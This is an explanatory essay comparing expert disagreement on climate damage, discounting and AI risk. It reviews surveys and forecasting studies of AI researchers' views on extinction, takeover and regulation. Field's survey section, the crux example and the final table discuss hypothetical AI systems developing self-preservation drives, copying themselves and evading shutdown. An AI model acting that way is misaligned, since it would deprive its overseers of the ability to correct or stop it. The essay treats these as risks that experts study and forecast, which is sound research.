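Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, mainly by burning fossil fuels. But that agreement doesn't settle how fast a government should cut emissions, which also depends on how much harm the warming will do and how much the government should spend now to benefit people not yet born.

The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, an influential model that compares the damage from warming with the cost of preventing it. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, asked 19 people, himself included, how much world output various amounts of warming would destroy. Eighteen of them gave figures. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reprinted the answers and the average for each group.

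| Group | Output lost if the world warms 3°C by 2090 | Output lost if it warms 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

This survey has become a famous example of disagreement between disciplines. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, say that the scientists expected thirty times as much damage as the mainstream economists. But the sentence they quote from Nordhaus is about the potential for a calamity, and the average losses in the table differ by a factor of about nine. The natural scientists' average also comes from only two people, one of whom expected 3°C of warming to cost 21% of output and the other 5%. A third refused to answer, and marvelled that economists would turn a single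 global temperature into an estimate of economic harm. So the survey is weak evidence about natural scientists in general, though it shows how far apart well-informed people could be.

Respondents' estimates differed partly because they counted different things as damage. Those who expected heavy damage tended to place more of it outside the national accounts, which record priced goods and services. One economist gave no weight to the existence of species and cared about ants only as a source of drugs. Another respondent warned that losing species could reduce incomes in the tropics, a factual claim that research could check.

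Roughgarden and Schneider showed how much this mattered for policy by running DICE with damage estimates drawn at random from the experts' answers. With Nordhaus's own damage estimate, the best carbon tax in 1995 was about $5 a ton. Across the random runs, the median tax was $23, the average was $40, and one run in twenty gave more than $193. The average was so much higher than the median because a few experts expected very severe damage. A government that plans around the typical expert would therefore set a much lower tax than one that gives weight to the most worried.

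Some of the disagreement came from a misreading. In 2008 the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and his colleagues published a review of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus cited it to support a damage formula without sharp thresholds. He wrote that the review found no critical tipping point with a time horizon of less than 300 years until the world had warmed by at least 3°C. But Lenton and his colleagues had warned that the Greenland ice sheet could pass its threshold at 1–2°C, possibly this century. The 300 years referred to how long the ice would then take to melt. Lenton is not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote the 2021 critique, but he does know what his own paper meant.

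Nordhaus himself listed the clash over species as an interesting research topic, but Keen and colleagues complain that nobody in his tradition explored the difference between scientists and economists in the following 25 years. If they are right, more research failed to settle the dispute partly because little of it addressed the point of disagreement. Still, a 2015 Institute for Policy Integrity survey of 365 economists who had published on climate change found broad agreement that emissions need to fall.

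### What is a harm in a hundred years worth today?

Even experts who agree about future damage can disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Economists usually convert a future cost into its present value with a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost shrinks for each year of delay. At a rate r, a harm of size H that is t years away has a present value of

H / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm of $1 trillion in 100 years has a present value of 1 / 1.01^100, or about 37%, of its full size, so preventing it would be worth up to $370 billion today. At 4%, the fraction is 1 / 1.04^100, or about 2%, and preventing the same harm would be worth only $20 billion.

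Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government used a discount rate of 1.4%, while William Nordhaus used 4.5%. A trillion dollars of harm a century from now is worth $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $12 billion at Nordhaus's. Mostly for this reason, they reached very different views on how fast to cut emissions.

The standard formula for the rate, the Ramsey rule, mixes facts with ethics:

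r = δ + η × g

The discount rate, which is how much less a harm counts for each year it is delayed, can be written as δ + ηg. Here g is the forecast growth rate of people's consumption, δ is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because that person lives later, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose Ida and Jon both expect growth of 1.5% a year. Ida thinks everyone's welfare counts equally whenever they live (δ = 0) and sets η at 1, so her rate is 1.5%. Jon sets δ at 1.5% and η at 2, so his rate is 4.5%. Although they agree on every fact, Ida would spend about eighteen times as much as Jon to prevent the same harm a century from now.

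Jon's high η partly reflects a concern for equality. At 1.5% growth, people in 100 years will be more than four times as rich, and he doubts that poorer people should pay to protect richer ones. If he expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year instead, his discount rate would fall to −0.5%, and he would give the future harm more weight than the same harm today.

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting to give separate answers for a growth forecast, a risk-free interest rate, δ, η and a recommended discount rate. They also asked how much weight governments should give to justice between generations and how much to forecasts of actual returns on investment. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, so the economists had not agreed on the ethical part. They also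 disagreed about how far the discount rate is an ethical question at all, though on average they gave more weight to justice than to market returns, and most thought both should count.

They agreed more closely on the rate itself. Their median recommendation was 2%, and over three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Individual recommendations ran from 0 to 10%, but 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. That range is much narrower than the gap between Stern and Nordhaus, though the trillion-dollar harm is still worth seven times as much at 1% as at 3%. Most of the economists recommended a rate that differed from what the Ramsey rule gives for their own answers, because they also considered uncertainty, nature and fairness. Another study, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found a similar result.

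### Can science supply both sides with facts?

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that more research often deepens this kind of dispute. Nature is so complicated that different disciplines study different parts of it with different methods, and each produces sound results. People with opposing values can therefore each find valid facts that support their positions. Sarewitz thought that apparent uncertainty is often a lack of fit between disciplines, and that further research gives each side more material. Arguing about the science also lets people avoid defending their values. He wanted people to argue about values openly and settle them through politics first, then use science to pursue the goals they had chosen.

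Kvakkestad's ecologists and molecular biologists fit this description closely. *The Deficit Model and the Forgotten Moral Values* makes the related argument that people who blame public opposition to new technology on ignorance overlook moral values. But among the Scandinavian scientists, doubters and supporters were divided by their views on how much anyone can predict, which is partly a factual question, rather than by their views on the moral standing of nature.

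The historian Naomi Oreskes, writing in the same issue of the journal, put more faith in science. She accepted that it rarely proves anything beyond dispute, but argued that it can produce a robust consensus that governments can act on. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), she and Erik Conway described how a few scientists with links to industry and conservative think tanks cast doubt on the evidence about tobacco smoke, acid rain and climate change. So the two sides' facts are not always equally sound. Nordhaus, for example, misread the tipping-point paper, which was a mistake regardless of his values.

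Research can also rule out some positions, even when it doesn't end a dispute. After 2016 it was much harder to oppose GM food by claiming it was causing an epidemic of cancer, and opponents had to rely more on other reasons. It's also unclear whether people can settle their values first. Ben, in the opening example, would change his mind about a rule once he thought the harm more than 3.3% likely, so he needs evidence about the harm to know whether he wants the rule. Sarewitz's argument also suits anyone who prefers to do nothing, because they can say that science will never decide the matter. He seems right that more of the same research won't end a dispute in which the two sides care about different questions, but he underrates research aimed at the question on which they differ.

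### How AI compares

Experts on gene crops and climate change agreed on some measures. A GM maize has a close conventional relative for comparison, and climate scientists share a record of global temperature. Experts on AI risk have not agreed on a baseline, so they can report different risks for the same chatbot. They can at least agree on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses that figure to pick out models for extra duties. But this test is based on how a model is made, so it has the same weakness as the process test for GM crops. A developer who finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could stay below the limit.

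Experts on AI risk also have fewer past events to learn from. The committee on GM crops could study twenty years of harvests and meals, with western Europe as a rough control group. AI has had incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but no catastrophe. People almost everywhere began using it at about the same time, so there is no clear control group. Climate economists have a similar problem, since no modern economy has been exposed to 3°C of global warming.

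Feedback is much faster for AI. Nordhaus asked his experts about 2090, and most of them will never learn whether they were right. A forecast of what AI models will be able to do next year can fail within months, so disputes about capabilities might end sooner than disputes about climate damage. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be tested as quickly if the danger appears only in models more capable than any that exist. Fast progress can also make rules obsolete. The committee found that American rules for gene crops were poorly suited to newer methods such as gene editing, and AI developers change their methods far more often than plant breeders do.

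As with AI, companies held much of the evidence on GM crops. Hilbeck and colleagues complained that seed developers denied material to researchers who would not sign contracts giving the developers control over publication. Still, the crops grew in open fields, and anyone could study the health of the livestock that ate them. Climate researchers rely largely on public data. By contrast, developers have not released the most capable AI models, and outsiders mostly learn about them from company reports and anonymous employees.

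The views of AI company employees are also harder to predict than those of GM company employees. All 11 GM company scientists in Kvakkestad's study supported GM crops, so critics knew which way to discount their opinions. AI companies employ some of the people most alarmed about AI, alongside others who think the problems are fixable. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the employer by assuming that insiders understate the danger, and they have few ways to check what insiders say.

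## Which AI experts want regulation, and do values or identity explain who does?

People who survey AI experts usually ask how dangerous AI is and seldom ask what governments should do about it. We can't infer the second answer from the first, because someone can think the danger is high and still oppose a rule, as Chloe did in the opening example. Two research teams did ask about rules, but one asked about a single unusual kind of AI, and the other surveyed students who mostly worked in other parts of computing.

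### Support for regulation

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that perceive or feel things from their own point of view.

| Statement about such systems | AI researchers | Public |
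|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate now (agree) | 41% | 66% |
| Governments should never regulate (disagree) | 78% | 70% |
| Governments should ban them (disagree) | 66% | 41% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now (agree) | 68% | 85% |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (agree) | 46% | 59% |

Researchers opposed never regulating even more firmly than the public did, but they split almost evenly, 41% to 40%, over regulating now. Most researchers doubted that there was anything to regulate yet, and their median estimate of the chance that the kind of system in question already existed was 1%. But the public's median was only 5%, and both groups gave 2050 as the median year by which such a system would be as likely as not to exist. People with similar forecasts of when the technology would arrive disagreed about when to regulate it.

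The public saw more danger in these systems, which may be part of the reason. Some researchers also seem to doubt governments in particular. Among researchers, support for developers putting safeguards in place now was 27 points higher than support for governments regulating now, compared with 19 points among the public. These researchers may expect regulators to be clumsy, as economically conservative nanoscientists perhaps did. The statement about safeguards didn't specify the risks, though, so some people may have been thinking of harm to the AI systems themselves.

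The best evidence on regulating AI in general is older. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2021 of 3,524 American adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most of the students had jobs in computing or engineering, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI. On a five-point scale, they supported the use of AI by 1.17 points more than the public did, and "careful management" of AI by 0.28 points more. Their support for government regulation differed from the public's by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper's abstract describes experts as more supportive of AI use "but not its regulation", which means that they supported regulation about as much as the public did, not that they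 opposed it.

The average also doesn't show how opinions differed between uses of AI. The public gave similar answers about six applications, from medical diagnosis to weapons. The students distinguished between them, and were much more likely than the public to want government regulation of predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Someone who knows the technology may reasonably have different opinions about regulating different uses of AI.

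In the largest survey of AI researchers, the question closest to policy is about the speed of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in 2025 and reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six top venues the year before. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, the current speed of 27% and faster progress of 39%. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry that rivals would race ahead during a slowdown. Amodei gives that worry as a reason to oppose a complete stop, but even without it most researchers did not favor slower progress. However, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which costs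 far less than a slowdown.

### How wording changes an estimate of risk

Grace and colleagues also tested how much the wording of their questions affected the answers. Respondents first assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person then received one of three randomly chosen questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

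| What people estimated | Share who put it at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once machines outdo human workers | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 41% |

Adding a time limit should lower the estimated chance of extinction, and it did. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by any route. Yet slightly more people gave the narrower outcome a probability of at least 10%. Chance could explain a four-point gap in samples of this size, though any gap should be in the other direction. Naming a cause may make extinction easier to imagine.

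The question about long-run outcomes covered the broadest event and asked people to assume that superior machines would arrive. It still produced the fewest high estimates, perhaps because dividing 100 points among five outcomes left people with less for each. The median was 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 5% or 10% for each of the three extinction questions.

Forecasts of timing depended even more on wording. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same about all occupations, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. Wording can affect laypeople far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly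 a million times lower than those who did not.

The UCL survey asked only what worried people most, and a ranking of worries can hide estimates like these. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. These ratings don't separate a harm's likelihood (p) from its severity (H), because a person may be concerned about a harm for either reason.

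The choice between 5% and 10% may matter less than it seems for someone deciding on a rule. Ben would switch sides at 3.3% and Chloe at 20%, so either median would persuade him but not her. Those thresholds assumed a harm only a hundred times as large as the cost of the rule. Extinction would be far worse, so a person who thought the rule would work could support it at a much lower probability.

Yet many researchers who see a serious risk evidently don't want to slow down. About 47% gave AI advances at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment, but only 35% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was among the 47%, about one researcher in eight would have put the risk at 10% or more and still preferred the current speed or a faster one. They may expect the benefits to be worth the risk, or doubt that slower progress would reduce it.

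### Who answers

Grace and colleagues got replies from 15% of the people they contacted, and Dreksler and colleagues from 6.2%. If 38% of the people who replied to Grace and colleagues saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, they make up about 6% of everyone invited. The true share of invitees with that view could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if nobody who didn't reply shared it, to 91%, if all of them did. Only information about the people who didn't reply can narrow that range.

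Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who answered their survey with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with people's forecasts, although women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

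A shortage of industry researchers among the respondents would probably change the overall figure very little. Suppose they made up 15% of those who answered and 25% of those who didn't, and only 20% of them saw a risk of 10% or more, about half the rate among everyone else. Correcting for the shortage would then lower the overall share from 38% to about 36%.

A bigger problem would arise if people replied because of their opinions on AI risk. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and paying $50. People who started the survey skipped very few questions. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts and campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. Those invited could still have recognised the names of the organisers, whose earlier surveys were well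 publicised.

Both teams drew their researchers from people who had published at the same six venues, so even a perfect response rate would have missed engineers who train unreleased models and publish nothing. Those engineers may know more than most published researchers about how frontier systems behave. The answers also date from 2023 and 2024, before the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and the calls from company heads for a slowdown. We can't infer from them what frontier developers think now.

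### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that could explain why one researcher puts existential risk from AI at 0.5% and another at 50%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements taken from common objections to work on AI safety.

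Experts who agreed with some statements tended to agree with certain others, and Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also want powerful AI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

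| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

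Safety researchers differ most from the others over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They also differ widely from the others over whether people could always switch off a system that misbehaves, but much less over whether advanced systems would try to preserve themselves. So an academic may half expect a system to try to preserve itself and still believe that people could switch it off. Believing that people could switch it off affects p directly. It also affects e, because someone who thinks developers can correct a faulty system at any time sees little need for a rule that makes them check it beforehand.

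The two outlooks are tendencies, and many people hold parts of both. Although 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The evidence about safety researchers is very thin. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, as we would expect if only seven people had answered. If so, a different seven could have given quite different averages. Most of Field's safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which supported the study.

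### Does learning about safety make researchers worry?

Field also asked how well people knew technical terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, like staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that the risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

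Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not having read the research. If so, it would be easy to reduce, because researchers who read more would become more worried and presumably more open to regulation. But worry can also lead people to read. Someone who already fears that AI will escape human control has more reason to learn the vocabulary of the field that studies it than someone who thinks the idea is silly.

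The correlation could even arise if reading and worry had no effect on each other. People who work on AI safety know the terms because of their jobs, and they are worried about AI, which is often why they took those jobs. Suppose the seven safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and the other respondents averaged 1, with a typical spread of 1.2 points. Even if knowing the term had no connection with worry within either group, the difference between the groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2 across the whole sample, nearly as strong as the one Field found.

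In Field's results, the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, and the results would support that about as well as they support Field's opposite conclusion. Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has considered the argument behind it. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, though far fewer knew the name for the idea.

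Finding out which comes first requires an experiment that changes what people read. Field ran a small one, giving each person one of four short texts at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment would have missed anything but a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and people seldom change their view of a profession's future that quickly.

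Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, where people who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. They also measured people only once, so thinking about the risks may have made people more worried, or worry may have made them think more about the risks. A university could test this by randomly assigning half of its machine-learning students to take a required course on AI safety in their first year and the other half to take it in their last. If the early group became more worried than the late group before the late group took the course, learning must have contributed. The course would have to include the best sceptical arguments, or the experiment would only show that hearing one side can persuade people.

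### Do politics and cultural values predict who wants rules?

To test whether values matter, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues adapted Kahan's measures of individualism and egalitarianism. They also measured general aversion to risk and techno-scepticism, meaning unease about new technology and distrust of its developers' motives. Their statistical model of the answers from the 3,524 members of the public accounted for 20% of the variation in support for government regulation of AI. Removing the effects of the four values reduced this to 8%, while removing people's views on how much AI would benefit them and society reduced it only to 19%. Similarly, the nanoscientists who expected larger benefits were no less keen on regulation overall.

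The details suggest that many people's views on AI regulation mainly reflect their views on government. Conservative and older people saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to see it used, but they were also less willing to let the government regulate it. If worry about AI drove support for regulation, they should have wanted more of it. People who lived in cities, earned more or did analytical work liked AI better and wanted more regulation. A conservative who dislikes AI but expects little good from regulators is in much the same position as Chloe.

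As with views on pollution, a link between individualism and support for regulation is weak evidence of how people judge the danger, because the individualism scale includes questions about government. A link between individualism and beliefs about AI would be more informative.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found links between cultural values and support for AI, but not the ones that Kahan's work on other technologies would lead us to expect. Egalitarians are usually warier than others of new industrial technology, but in this survey both they and individualists were more supportive of AI. So in 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, AI had probably not yet become a marker of group membership as climate change had. Attitudes may have hardened since.

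The students allow only a rough test of whether the same values matter among people with technical training. They were less individualistic, less sceptical of technology and more left-wing than the public. Conservatives wanted less regulation, so on politics alone we would expect the students to support it more than the public did, but they did not. Distrust of national governments may have reduced their support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI experts trusted scientific and international organisations more than their own governments to manage AI.

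There were too few students for the full model, so the researchers used a simpler one, and only to predict support for using AI. In that model, more egalitarian students were less favourable to AI weapons, whereas more egalitarian members of the public were more favourable. Both groups had just read that such weapons might put fewer soldiers in danger, but the students may also have known the arguments against the weapons. The same value can lead people to opposite conclusions when they believe different things about the technology.

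O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also considered whether people in technology see benefits wherever their profession stands to gain. The students rated self-driving cars 1.29 points and the automation of work 0.76 points better for society than the public did. But they rated the systems that recommend news and products slightly lower. Professional interest alone would not explain that, because technology companies make a great deal of money from these systems. The students were also younger, richer and better educated than the public, and all three predict a favourable view of AI.

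Dreksler and colleagues come closer to the experts in the regulation debate by surveying researchers as well as the public. They asked both groups to place themselves on a scale from left (0) to right (10), then tested whether this predicted their other answers. Right-wing members of the public were less likely to want immediate government regulation of AI systems with subjective experience, and more likely to want none at all. The team reports no such link among the researchers.

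That result would fit the idea that training protects people's judgement within their own field, as it seemed to do for judges. But only about 250 researchers rated each statement. With that many people, a simple test would detect a correlation of 0.2 roughly nine times in ten and miss a correlation of 0.1 about two times in three. The correlations between toxicologists' values and their perceptions of risk were about 0.2. So politics probably doesn't strongly influence these researchers' views of regulation, but it may well have a weak influence.

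Politics did predict some of the researchers' other answers. Those further to the right were less willing to protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience and more willing to protect the welfare of businesses. These are moral questions, on which technical training gives no guidance. Dreksler and colleagues ran many such tests without correcting for their number, so some of the links will be due to chance. Women among the researchers were more likely than men to want regulation now and also more likely to want none ever, which seems a reason for caution. The sample included few women, and different people saw different statements.

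### A study that could test for identity

None of these four surveys measured both the cultural worldviews of people who build frontier AI and their views on regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured worldviews, but among the public and students. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed published researchers but asked only about their left-right political views, and the survey concerned a kind of AI that most respondents thought did not yet exist. Field found clusters of beliefs about machines, which might reflect group loyalty or different guesses about how the technology works.

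A better study would invite staff of the frontier companies, whether or not they publish, as well as academics, safety researchers and people who work on policy. The companies would need to let an independent team draw names at random from their payrolls and promise that no employer would see the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, the team would need about 350 replies from each group it wanted to analyze separately. At a 10% response rate, that means 3,500 invitations per group. Some companies probably employ fewer people than that in relevant jobs, so their help in raising the response rate would be important.

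Participants would answer Kahan's questions before anyone mentioned AI, because the topic might influence their answers. But those questions may miss the loyalties that matter here. Field notes that people arguing about AI online have begun calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", and two people with the same views on equality and individual freedom can belong to opposite camps. So the researchers should also ask participants whose respect they would be sorry to lose, and whether those people favour faster or slower AI development.

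Next, participants would consider one precisely described rule, such as compulsory outside testing before a company releases a model. They would separately estimate the probability of a defined harm without the rule, the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and the rule's cost. They would also say how much cost they would accept to avoid a given amount of harm. The researchers could then see where a link between worldview and views on regulation comes from. If individualists expected as much harm as everyone else but thought the rule would prevent less of it, the disagreement would be about government rather than AI.

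The last part would test how people handle evidence. Everyone would read the same invented report of a safety test, with the same methods and data, but the researchers would randomly vary whether the result was alarming or reassuring, and whether the report came from a safety organisation or from a company known for playing down the risks. Beforehand, participants would say how probable each result would be if the models were dangerous and if they were safe, and how much they trusted each organisation. From those answers the researchers could calculate how much the report should change each person's view, as Tappin and colleagues did with partisan questions.

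If people changed their views about as much as the evidence warranted, whichever camp the result suited, differences in their starting beliefs and in whom they trust would be enough to explain their disagreement. If they moved too far when the result pleased their camp and too little when it didn't, and this bias was stronger in people who cared more about their camp's approval, that would be evidence of identity-protective reasoning among experts. The researchers should also give the same people a report on a politicised subject outside their field, such as gun laws. Like the judges, AI experts may reason more carefully within their own field, but they may not, because they have no past catastrophes to learn from.

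## Do experts and forecasters converge when they argue over the same material?

Field's survey and the others recorded people's views at one moment, so they can't show whether arguing with a well-informed opponent would have changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two long projects to find out. In both, people who disagreed about AI argued over much the same material, and their estimates of the danger hardly changed.

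### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular threats answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The organisers gave them an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

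The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every cause of extinction, but the difference was widest for AI.

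Readers of the results suspected that the participants had not debated the question thoroughly enough. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that even a smart person could not absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that team chat had dwindled. Another, Peter McCluskey, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

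### Eight weeks of argument in pairs

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to address these complaints by running an adversarial collaboration on AI alone. Eleven "sceptics" came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group, and others came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

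This way of recruiting limits what the study can show. The concerned participants had expertise and belonged to a community that takes the danger seriously, so nobody can tell from their forecasts whether their expertise or their community made them worry. The sceptics had already spent months in discussion during the tournament, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

The sceptics prepared by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most also questioned specialists in three seminars. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

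The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project counted extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the medians were still more than a hundredfold apart. The two groups' ranges nearly met, with the most worried sceptic ending at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

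Even this small movement owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Another went from 65% to 55%, partly because the discussions made a takeover without extinction seem more likely. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. One sceptic doubled a forecast from 0.01% to 0.02% because most people had given higher ones, a reason Elga and Christensen would accept.

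Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap: the two sides might not have understood each other, they might expect different things of the next few years, they might expect different things of the distant future, or they might disagree about something deeper than AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants said that AI is improving fast, that nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and that competition makes developers careless. Each side described its opponents' arguments largely as the opponents did.

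A reader of the institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This omission may matter a great deal. If someone lists four independent conditions and gives each a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. If all four must hold for humanity to die out, the chance of extinction is therefore about 6%, but if all four must hold for humanity to survive, it is about 94%. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the first style of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

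Both calculations can mislead, because the first ignores other routes to disaster and the second ignores other routes to safety. So two people can understand each other's steps, and even agree on how likely each one is, but still disagree about whether disaster or safety requires several things to all happen. After so many hours of discussion, poor listening is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

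### What could change their minds by 2030?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. For each event, participants estimated its probability and then made a conditional forecast of the chance of catastrophe if the event occurred.

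To rank the events, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about one question from the answer to another. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the event that might be a crux. Then

value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D measures how far a new estimate a is from an old estimate b. The formula weights each possible move by its probability.

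Suppose Kate puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the two values of D are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. For a perfect oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be 0.217. Learning whether an AI has copied itself and avoided shutdown by 2030 is therefore about 2% as informative to her as the oracle, which is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

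An event has no value if it would not change the estimate. The data files for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* include an example in which someone gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people, but would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

The table gives group medians for five of the events. The organisers took each median separately, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

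| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
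| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

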